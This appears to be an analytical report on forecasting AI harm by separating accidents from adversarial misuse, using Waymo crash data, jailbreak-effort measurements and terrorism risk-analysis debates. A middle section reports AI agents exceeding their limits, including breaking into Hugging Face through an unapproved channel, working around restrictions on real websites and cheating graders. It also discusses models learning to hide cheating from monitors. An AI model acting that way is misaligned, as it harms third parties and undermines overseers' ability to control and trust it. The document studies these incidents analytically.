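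Suppose misuse that needs no malfunction does 40 units of harm, pure malfunction does 40, and misuse that happens only because a safeguard failed does 20. The adversarial share of harm is 60% if the third group counts as misuse and 40% if it counts as malfunction.

Which count is more useful depends on what users would do after the safeguard was repaired. If everyone who got past the broken safeguard would give up once it worked, the repair would remove all 20 units, just as fixing a fault does. If they would all switch to another AI model, the repair would remove nothing. If half would switch, 10 units behave like malfunction and 10 like misuse, and the share is 50%.

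Grok's users were probably closer to the first case. Many were using a feature the update had put in front of them, and making such images elsewhere would have taken more effort. After the outcry, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The hackers who took over Instagram accounts were selling some of them, so they had more reason to look for another way in.

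The word "misuse" can also mislead. American officials blamed the Tesla crashes partly on drivers' misuse of Autopilot, and OpenAI told a court that a teenager who died had misused ChatGPT. In both cases the word means that someone relied on a product in a way its maker had warned against. Nobody was trying to harm anyone else, so these deaths should be counted with accidents.

### Which figure to use

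The ranges below leave out war and structural harm, and count safeguard failures as misuse when someone exploited them on purpose.

| Measure | Adversarial share | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | about 30–60% | How many incidents will the press, police and moderators deal with next year? |
| Reported incidents at companies listed in the United States | 8% or somewhat more | What kinds of claims should a large AI company or its insurer expect? |
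| Money lost | about 25–90% | How much should banks set aside for AI fraud? For this, the FBI's dollar figure is more useful than the share. |
| Recorded deaths and injuries | about 0–20% | Which products should safety regulators examine first? |
| Expected future harm | below 10% to above 90% | How much harm will AI do in total, including disasters that have not happened? |

The misuse share in one row is a poor guide to the share in another. Using the incident count to predict deaths would greatly overestimate killings by attackers, and using past deaths to set policy on biological weapons would ignore most of the danger.

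Only the last row addresses the total harm from AI, and its range is too wide for a single number. Forecasters can narrow it by estimating everyday harm and rare disasters separately. For everyday harm, the incident counts and money figures are a reasonable start, and both are consistent with a share of about half. For disasters, forecasters should give the yearly chance and size of each one they have in mind, so that others can see which guess produces the result.

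## Do AI errors and AI attacks follow different curves?

A forecaster needs to know what share of AI harm comes from attackers only if AI errors and attacks on AI change at different rates. The best data on errors comes from driverless cars, because American regulators make companies report crashes and Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. The best evidence on attacks comes from testers who measure how long they take to get past a model's safeguards.

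### Driverless cars

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives injury crashes in three successive reports.

| Data up to | Driverless miles so far | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% fewer |
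| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The human rate comes from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate for June would be about 2.6 and Waymo's lead would shrink from 82% to 74%.

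Each rate is an average over every mile since the service began, so it is slow to show a recent change. Waymo's published percentages imply 122 injury crashes through December and 183 through June. The difference is 61 crashes in the 100.6 million miles of early 2026, or 0.61 per million. That is 15% below the earlier average, but with so few crashes the true change could be anywhere from a 38% fall to a 15% rise.

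If the power law that fits the airline record has held since Waymo's first mile, these numbers give an α of about 0.12. Flying has an α of about 1.2, and the theory of software testing predicts 1 for accidental failures. Given the role of chance, Waymo's true α could be about 0.3, but it is unlikely to be much higher. So far the cars have improved far more slowly with experience than airliners did.

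One reason may be that Waymo keeps adding new streets, which may introduce new errors much as new code introduces new bugs in a program. Between December and June, its total mileage grew by 34% in Phoenix, its most familiar city, and by 77% in Los Angeles, where its injury rate is highest. The injury rate fell by 3% to 20% in each of the four cities that appear in both reports, but the overall rate fell by only 6%.

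Another reason is that Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. By June its cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and in two that involved no other vehicle, where humans would have had 72. But they had been in 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than humans would have had. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. If many of them are human drivers running into a Waymo, better software can prevent only some, and Waymo can't reduce its crash rate below a certain level by itself.

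Waymo's crashes with serious injuries are too rare to show a trend. The reports imply a total of three by December and still three in June, while human drivers would have had about 20 more over the added miles. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have had about two more on average, with about a one in six chance of having none. Waymo also leaves a case out of this count until it has the police report.

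Older figures can't be added to the series. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, cites a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gives 73% for about 22 million miles in September 2024. In October 2024 Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity and changed how it adjusted the rate for human drivers, according to its release notes (2025). The rise from 73% to 82% may therefore come partly from the new method.

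Outside researchers have confirmed Waymo's lead over human drivers, but not its size. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The difference was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

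The IIHS counted milder crashes than those in Waymo's injury figure, and according to Waymo's release notes, California police records miss many crashes that only damage property. Missing records would make human drivers look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is also in California, so under-reporting can explain the San Francisco result only if it is much worse there than in Los Angeles.

TechSpot lists reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without a passenger, so no occupant could be injured. Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because the ones counted here are for harm to other people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study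 of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

There is therefore strong evidence that safety improves greatly when software replaces a human driver, but only weak evidence that the software then keeps getting safer as fast as aircraft did. Waymo did much of its learning before it removed the driver, so its published record may begin on the flat part of the curve.

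### Failed tasks and wrong facts

Chatbots and AI agents have no equivalent of the crash report, but testers have given the same kinds of task to successive models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models of late 2023 failed more than 95% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models failed fewer than 60%. On computer security tasks at the level of an apprentice, failures fell from almost 90% in early 2024 to about 50%. The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all the basic tasks in AISI's security tests since at least February 2026.

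On a fixed set of tasks, failures fall quickly, and on easy tasks they reach zero. Failures per use may not fall, because people give better models harder work. For example, an agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in 5% of its steps finishes a 32-step job about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If developers halve the error rate, it finishes the same job about 44% of the time. If its user then gives it a job twice as long, the success rate drops back to about 20%. AISI estimates that the length of the security tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every eight months. A user who always gave an agent the longest job it could finish half the time would see it fail half the time, however much it improved.

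Factual errors have not fallen as steadily as task failures. AISI had models discuss politics with people and checked the models' claims. Among open models that AISI trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. Accuracy varied widely among companies' own models, and some of the most advanced were about as accurate as much smaller ones. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts made it more persuasive but less accurate. So errors can persist even without an attacker when developers or users want something that conflicts with accuracy.

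### The effort to defeat safeguards

AISI's testers also pose as attackers. They record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. Davies (2025) gave several comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work.

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, requests about biological weapons | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
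| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, requests about other harms and about biological weapons | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The effort has therefore risen about 40-fold in the best case. That comparison covers two models and the most heavily defended subject, so it doesn't show a trend for the whole industry. An expert needs far less time for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't repair these models after release, and users can switch off many of the safeguards.

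AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so the attackers' success rate had not fallen. The next year, AISI's experts got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The first sign that attackers might sometimes fail came in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Someone willing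 to spend more might still have succeeded against the first two.

Safeguards raise C, the cost in the earlier condition for a worthwhile attack. A cost of $14,000 would deter most fraudsters, but an attacker who could use any of the four models would pay only what it costs to break the weakest. Attackers can also reuse a successful attack until the developer repairs the flaw. If a thousand criminals shared one that cost $14,000 to find, each would need to pay only $14. In AISI's comparison, the ten-minute success used a weakness that was already public.

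Expert hours are also an unstable measure of a safeguard's strength. Davies said that every time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. If a few hours of computer time can replace seven hours of expert work, a safeguard can get weaker without anyone changing it.

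Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied this adaptation in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adjusted to each defence got through most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used attacks that took no account of the defence, so they measured something closer to an accident rate.

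### Will attackers keep winning?

Williams-King and colleagues expect this pattern to continue until developers find more principled defences. They argue that developers block the particular trick an attacker used and leave many similar ones open, as software companies did for decades. A principled defence would prevent a whole family of attacks at once. Google's move to programming languages that rule out memory mistakes is an example from ordinary software.

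Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2025 study, gave a similar warning in a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he described how his own field had tried to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. The field had made very little progress after about ten years and thousands of papers, and he urged alignment researchers not to repeat its mistakes. Their problem is probably harder, because it is much more difficult to define a harmful answer than a picture of a cat.

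Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, was more hopeful in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). He treated safety as one of an AI system's capabilities, which should improve like the others as developers put more resources into it. He also expected companies to spend more on safety as they use AI for more important work. Because markets and technical work both take time to adjust, he did not accept that safety will take care of itself, though he saw some truth in the idea.

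The hopeful view has two versions. The first is that models become harder to misuse simply by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack in a public contest, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The second is that safeguards improve when companies spend money on them. The 40-fold rise in effort supports this, and Davies attributes the gains to investment, not to smarter models.

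The gains are also uneven, which fits the second version. Companies spent most on safeguards against biological weapons, where getting a harmful request through takes hours, and less on other harms, where it can take ten minutes. Harm from misuse might then fall for the worst attacks and stay level for common fraud. AISI claims only that strong safeguards give others time to prepare. A given level of capability becomes cheaper to build every year, so somebody will eventually offer it without safeguards.

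### Malfunctions that look for another way

So far the divide between errors and attacks holds, though less neatly than in aviation. Several incidents in 2026 don't fit on either side.

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

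*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes milder cases, in which Anthropic's model Claude took unrequested actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

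AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's security tests took sustained action against real people, beyond anything in their task.

Nobody intended these harms, so they count as malfunctions. But unlike worn engine parts, which don't adapt to repairs, some of these agents found another route when a restriction blocked them, as attackers do in step 2 of the argument.

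In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) found one way training can produce such behaviour. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward. A model that has learned to aim for a good score may treat a rule as an obstacle if following it would lower the score.

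### Accident or opponent?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued years before these incidents that developers should treat advanced AI as a security problem. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) distinguishes ordinary paranoia from a security mindset. Someone with ordinary paranoia thinks of possible attacks and blocks each one. Someone with a security mindset looks for a design whose safety depends on a few simple assumptions, because an opponent will think of attacks the designer missed. Yudkowsky extended this to AI, arguing that a capable system searching for ways to reach its goal will also find the gaps in its restrictions, even if it has no wish to do harm. On this view, developers should avoid building a system that searches for such gaps, because they can't expect to close every gap first.

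In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that security is unusually hard because clever people are looking for flaws, a problem most engineering doesn't face. He argued that training an AI model does not by itself create such an opponent, so lessons from computer security may mislead people who work on AI.

The incidents of 2026 weaken Pope's reply, because agents searched for gaps even though nobody had trained them to be opponents. But the incidents don't fully support Yudkowsky either. As far as investigators could tell, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do well on a test. A developer can change what a test rewards, but can't change a criminal's goals that way.

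The best reason to put these failures on the accident curve is that developers control the system. They can read its records, retrain it, switch it off and run the same test a thousand times, which no investigator could do with a hijacker. The agents also usually run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can intervene directly, as airport security could with hijackers at the gate. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of the paused tests within about two months, whereas a fix in aviation can take decades to reach the whole fleet.

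But most of those changes close routes without making an agent less inclined to look for one, and the newest models seem more inclined than older ones. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tests more often than every other publicly available model it had tried in the same setting. Both results concern OpenAI's models, and because they come from tests, they don't show how often such behaviour harms anyone. Still, on a learning curve, such behaviour would become less common in newer models.

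Retraining may also fail in a way that no aircraft repair does. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of every 100 tasks, and the developer's monitor catches eight of those cases. The developer then trains the model against those eight.

1. If the training removes the tendency to cheat, the agent stops cheating altogether, and the monitor catches nothing.
2. If the training only teaches the model to avoid what the monitor notices, the agent may still cheat in 10 tasks, and the monitor again catches nothing.

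The developer's records show the same improvement in both cases, from eight to zero. In the first case the failure has followed the accident curve, but in the second it has adapted to the defence, as an attacker would. METR raised this concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting the misbehaviour, but warned that future models might become better at concealing it.

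The developer's advantage therefore depends on seeing what the model does, and AISI's 2025 report gives mixed evidence on that. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed, and found none. But when AISI told models to underperform, its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a complicated task than on small models. An honest mistake on a hard task looks much like a deliberate one, so the search might have missed some cases.

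Developers could settle much of this by experiment. They could close the route that an agent used, leave others open, and run the same model again many times. If the total number of workarounds fell by about the share that had used the closed route, the failure would resemble an accident with several independent causes. If the number barely changed, the agent would be switching routes, like the attacker with three ways into a system. Developers could then retrain the model and repeat the test with routes that the training had not covered. Fewer workarounds on those routes would suggest that the training had weakened the model's general tendency to use them.

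Without such results, it is safer to classify these failures by how developers have repaired them. A failure belongs on the accident curve if developers have removed its cause, such as a scoring rule that rewarded cheating, and with the attacks if they have only blocked the route to it, even though nobody meant any harm.

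## What the adversarial share does to a forecast

Once forecasters have decided which failures behave like accidents and which like attacks, they can forecast the two groups separately and add the results. In each group, yearly harm is harm per use multiplied by exposure:

H(t) = U(t) · A(t) + U(t) · M(t)

H(t) is total harm in year t, and U(t) is the number of uses in that year. A(t) is accident harm per use, and M(t) is harm per use from misuse and attacks. If each of these changes by a steady percentage every year, the formula becomes

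H(t) = H₀ · (1 + g)^t · [(1 − s) · (1 − a)^t + s · (1 − m)^t]

H₀ is harm today, g is the yearly growth in use, and s is today's adversarial share. Each year, accident harm per use falls by a fraction a and attack harm per use falls by a fraction m. m is zero if attacks per use stay level and negative if they rise.

### An illustration

In this invented example, harm starts at 100 units a year, 30 of them caused by attackers. Use grows 30% a year, accidents per use fall 20% a year, and attacks per use stay level.

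1. After ten years, use is 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.786 times what it was.
2. Accident harm per use is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 of what it was, so accidents do 70 · 13.786 · 0.107 ≈ 103.6 units of harm.
3. Attacks do 30 · 13.786 ≈ 413.6 units.
4. The total is about 517 units, of which attacks make up 80%.

| Adversarial share today | Total harm after ten years | Adversarial share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 148 | 0% |
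| 10% | 271 | 51% |
| 30% | 517 | 80% |
| 60% | 886 | 93% |

An adversarial share of only 10% today nearly doubles the forecast harm in year ten. The share grows as accidents become rarer, so today's figure is a poor guide to how much attacks will matter in a decade.

Harm per use falls faster in the early years than in the later ones. In the 30% case, it falls by 14% in the first year, which looks as good as aviation's record or better. By the tenth year it is falling by only about 5% a year, because most of the remaining harm comes from attacks.

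### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the 30% case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the 30% case | Range tried | Total harm after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per use | level | falling 10% to rising 10% a year | 248 to 1,176 |
| Growth in use | 30% a year | 20% to 40% a year | 232 to 1,085 |
| Adversarial share today | 30% | 10% to 60% | 271 to 886 |
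| Accidents per use | falling 20% a year | falling 30% to falling 10% a year | 441 to 750 |

The trend in attacks and the growth in use affect the forecast about equally, each changing it almost fivefold. Forecasters are more likely to disagree about attacks, because AI companies can count how much people use their products but nobody has a reliable yearly series of attacks per use.

When the adversarial share is small, the order changes, and the accident rate affects the total more than the attack rate does. With a share of 10%, the total roughly doubles, from 271 to about 570, if the accident rate falls by 10% a year instead of 20%. If attacks per use fall by 10% a year, the total drops by a third, from 271 to 181.

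A 20% annual fall in accidents is also optimistic by some standards. Airline passengers' risk of dying fell by about 7.4% a year. At that pace, with use growing 30% a year, accident harm would rise more than sixfold in ten years even without attackers. Aviation had the advantage of slower growth in use.

Accumulated use may predict the fall in accidents better than calendar time does. If accidents fell with accumulated use as they did in aviation, they would fall about 27% a year with 30% growth. If they fell as slowly as Waymo's injury crashes have so far, they would fall about 3% a year. At the slower rate, total harm after ten years would be 1,006 with no adversarial share and 1,230 with a share of 60%. The adversarial share makes a large difference only if accidents fall more steeply than attacks.

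A sudden surge in attacks matters mainly if it lasts. If attacks per use double in year five and stay at the new level, harm in year ten is 931 units instead of 517. If they return to the old level after a year, harm in year ten is still 517 units, and the surge adds only about 4% to total harm over the decade. The model of a stock of flaws predicts a temporary surge when a new tool speeds up both attackers and defenders.

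### Same data, different forecasts

Three forecasters could agree about the first few years and still disagree several-fold about the tenth. Anna doesn't separate accidents from attacks and assumes that harm per use falls 14% a year. Ben uses the assumptions of the 30% case. Clara thinks attackers cause only 10% of harm today, but attacks per use are rising 30% a year. She agrees with Ben about accidents, and all three expect use to grow 30% a year.

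| Year | Anna's total | Ben's total | Clara's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 111 |
| 2 | 125 | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | 140 | 145 | 150 |
| 10 | 305 | 517 | 2,034 |

Anna's and Clara's totals differ by about 1% after two years and 7% after three. Incident counts are not accurate enough to show who is right from differences that small. By year ten, Clara's total is almost seven times Anna's.

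Recording attacks separately would settle part of the dispute much sooner. In year two, Ben expects attackers to cause 51 units of harm and Clara expects 29, although both expect the same total harm. Over the following year, Clara expects attack harm to grow by 69% and Ben expects 30%.

### Do attacks have a base rate?

All three forecasters assume that attacks happen at a rate they can project forward. Risk analysts in the United States argued over that assumption after the Department of Homeland Security assessed the danger of biological terrorism in 2006. To rank 28 biological agents by risk, the department drew an event tree, a diagram of the steps from a terrorist group's decision to attack to the resulting deaths, and experts gave a probability for each step. Engineers use the same method for reactor failures.

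A National Research Council committee reviewed the work in 2008 and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until the department had corrected its faults. Some of these were mathematical errors, but the committee objected more deeply to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The experts based their probabilities on past events, whereas a terrorist looks ahead and adjusts his tactics to any weakness he sees. The probability that he chooses a particular course should therefore be "an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also thought that every assumption in the assessment would change after a first attack, much as passengers stopped assuming after 11 September 2001 that a hijacked plane would land.

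Five members of the committee also argued, in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), that this method would have made the danger of the 11 September attacks look insignificant beforehand. Experts would have put a small probability on the World Trade Center as the target and another on aeroplanes as the weapon, then multiplied the two.

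This is partly a problem of how people read the results. If experts spread their estimate over 100 targets and 20 weapons, each of the 2,000 combinations gets 0.05% of it on average, however likely an attack is. The combinations add up to the whole risk, but a department that uses the list to decide what to prepare for looks at them one at a time, and an attacker needs only one.

The event tree elaborates a formula that the department also used, in which risk is threat (the chance of an attack) times vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) times consequence. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox listed several faults in this formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). The numbers are subjective, a target's score does not show how best to spend a budget, and the risks of separate targets cannot simply be added. The formula also gives wrong results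 when its three factors are correlated.

For example, suppose guards protect a building on half of all days. An attack would succeed 10% of the time on a guarded day and 90% on an unguarded one, so vulnerability averages 50%. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is also 50%, and a success would do 100 units of damage. Multiplying these gives an expected damage of 0.5 · 0.5 · 100 = 25 units. That is right for a hazard like a storm, whose timing doesn't depend on the guards. But an attacker who watches the building will come on an unguarded day, so the expected damage is 0.5 · 0.9 · 100 = 45 units.

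Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the department's approach in their 2010 article *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows at the time, for terrorism as much as for earthquakes or reactor failures.

They have a point about the building. If vulnerability means the chance of success given that an attack happens, then the right figure is 90%, and the formula gives 45%. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but the right numbers to put into it are hard to find. Brown and Cox replied to Ezell's article with cases in which past attacks give the wrong numbers. They invented the following record.

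| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for both elite and ordinary attackers, and it looks weaker in the bottom row only because the elite have rarely tried it. A defender who sees only that row concludes that type A is four times as dangerous and strengthens the defences against it. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, their success rate will roughly double. The base rates in the bottom row are accurate, but they are misleading because they reflect the choices attackers made under the old defences.

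Brown and Cox also pointed out that the chance of success depends on the attacker's patience. An attacker who waits until he is 90% sure of success will attack less often than one who settles for 50%, but a larger share of his attacks will succeed. Stronger defences might change how long he waits, and an average of past attacks would not show that.

Ezell objected that small examples like these don't prove that the alternative methods would work on real terrorism problems. His critics answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both are right, since the examples show that fixed probabilities can fail, but not how often they do.

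A forecaster could have relied on the average rate of hijackings for most of the 1968–1972 wave, but the security measures of early 1973 made that average useless in the United States within months. Base rates for attacks can therefore hold while defences stay the same, especially when there are thousands of separate offenders, as in online fraud. They are least useful for judging a new defence or forecasting a rare disaster that depends on one group's decision.

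### Modelling the attacker's choice

The alternative is to work out what an attacker would choose if he saw the defences. The National Academies' chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three ways to do this. Analysts can keep the event tree but replace the probabilities at a terrorist's decisions with whichever option does the most damage. They can use game theory, with random variation in the results of each pair of choices. Or they can solve a problem in three stages. The defender makes visible investments, the attacker picks the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever he has already bought. In symbols, the defender looks for

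min over d of max over a of [D(d, a) − R(d, a)]

Here d is a set of defences and a is an attack. D(d, a) is the damage the attack would do, and R(d, a) is the most damage the defender could then prevent, for example with stored vaccines.

Suppose a terrorist group can use germ X or germ Y, and the government can afford one of three measures. The table gives deaths in thousands after the government has done all it can, again with invented numbers.

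| Measure | Deaths if the group uses X | Deaths if it uses Y | Average, if X has an 80% chance | Deaths if the group sees the measure and responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against X | 20 | 60 | 28 | 60 |
| Vaccine against Y | 100 | 10 | 82 | 100 |
| More hospital beds | 50 | 40 | 48 | 50 |

Experts who think there is an 80% chance that the group will use X would buy the vaccine against X and forecast 28,000 deaths. But a group that sees the vaccine would use Y instead and kill 60,000 people. Hospital beds are the better choice against a group that adapts, although they look much worse under the experts' odds.

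The committee acknowledged that this approach is very conservative because it assumes the worst attack the enemy can manage. If the enemy had an aim other than killing as many people as possible, the defender would do better than the model predicts.

The approach also leaves out the frequency of attacks, which forecasters need for the two-part formula. The committee advised the department to drop the stage of the event tree that estimated how often groups would start an attack. The remaining analysis can show which attack a group would choose and how bad it would be, but not whether to expect one every year or one every century.

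Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' forecasts of political and military events did slightly worse than random guesses. They recommend listing all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, rather than looking for a single one, and then choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. A forecaster of AI harm can treat the attack term similarly by reporting the totals for several trends, such as the 248 to 1,176 units in the example, and noting which defences would make each more likely.

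### FIRST's forecast for 2026

A forecast from early 2026 shows how far a projection can miss even where attackers play little part. FIRST (the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams), a non-profit association, predicts each year how many CVEs (publicly numbered software vulnerabilities) organisations will publish. On 11 February, its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

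FIRST built a new statistical model from past CVE records, with a forecast range that extends further above the median than below it. FIRST needed this change because the 2025 total had ended at the upper limit of that year's forecast, Computer Weekly reports.

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, and another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 by the next morning, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). With almost seven weeks left in the year, these totals were 69% and 64% above the forecast's median but still inside its interval. At September's pace of about 500 a day, the year would end with between 121,000 and 125,000 CVEs, a little above the upper limit. A slowdown of 15% to 30%, depending on the count, would keep the total inside the interval.

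The interval fairly reflected the uncertainty, but its upper bound was almost four times its lower bound. That range was too wide to be much help to a company deciding how many people to hire to install fixes.

In June, FIRST used data up to April to revise the forecast to about 66,000, and the count passed that figure in mid-September. Jerry Gamblin, a co-author of FIRST's forecast, explained in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) that its model assumed organisations would go on publishing CVEs in the same way. The monthly figures below are approximate because they combine his counts with those in DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, which come from a different database.

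| Period in 2026 | CVEs published per month | Revised forecast per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–April | 5,100 | |
| May–July | 8,900 | 5,500 |
| August | 12,700 | 5,500 |
| September | 15,100 | 5,700 |

The table also shows that nearly all of the forecast's miss came after April. If the published median is spread evenly over the year, the count for the first four months was only about 4% above it. Gamblin wrote in May that the count was already 46% above the forecast, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeated the figure, but he was using a yearly total of 43,757, well below the median.

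### Adversary, tool or reporting?

Attackers can't explain the forecast's error, because even if defenders had found every exploited flaw by investigating an attack, those flaws would account for less than 3% of the increase over 2025.

Changes in reporting explain much of the growth early in the year. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. According to Gamblin, it had more staff on the work and was numbering flaws that it had already announced without CVE numbers. VulnCheck's own total rose from 26 to 837 because it numbers flaws that no other organisation has claimed. Gamblin concluded that the catalogue was growing but that software had not suddenly become less secure. He expected GitHub's growth to level off once it had cleared its backlog.

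A new tool better fits the timing of the increase after April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, on 7 April, and DefectDojo reports that models of this class went on sale in June. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI searches. Yet VulnCheck credits only 442 CVEs to Anthropic's programme, about 0.5% of the year's total. If Bressers is right, the rest of the AI-found flaws came from many other researchers and companies.

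DefectDojo, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, gives a third cause, that programmers write code faster with AI and more code contains more flaws. It cites a survey in which 97% of 831 engineers used AI coding assistants, but that figure doesn't show how many flaws the assistants added.

Researchers could separate these explanations by checking when each flaw was announced and when the code containing it was written. GitHub's backlog consists of flaws that somebody had already announced. AI searches of existing programs should turn up old flaws that nobody had announced, and faster programming should produce flaws in recently written code. Without those dates, the monthly counts are evidence that a new tool was the main cause of the rise after April, but they can't show how much of the rise it caused.

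FIRST's forecast failed because the past cases in its reference class came from a time when flaws were hard to find. The same problem could affect forecasts of accidents as easily as forecasts of attacks. A forecaster of AI accidents would face it if a better testing tool suddenly revealed thousands of existing errors.

The number of CVEs is also a poor measure of harm. Lists of flaws that attackers have used are a better one, and they grew more slowly. The list kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gained 324 entries in 2026 by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several such lists, shows 674 in the first eight months of 2026 and 852 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 19% higher in 2026. But VulnCheck reports that the exploited share stayed near 1.4% while the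 total number of CVEs doubled, which implies that the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

By all three measures, attackers used more flaws in 2026 than in 2025. Unless people's use of software grew by at least a fifth in a year, attacks per use rose too. The lists record when somebody noticed an attack, so better detection may account for part of the increase. One year of data is also too little to tell a passing surge from a lasting rise. In the ten-year example, total harm is 517 units if the surge passes and 931 if the rise lasts.
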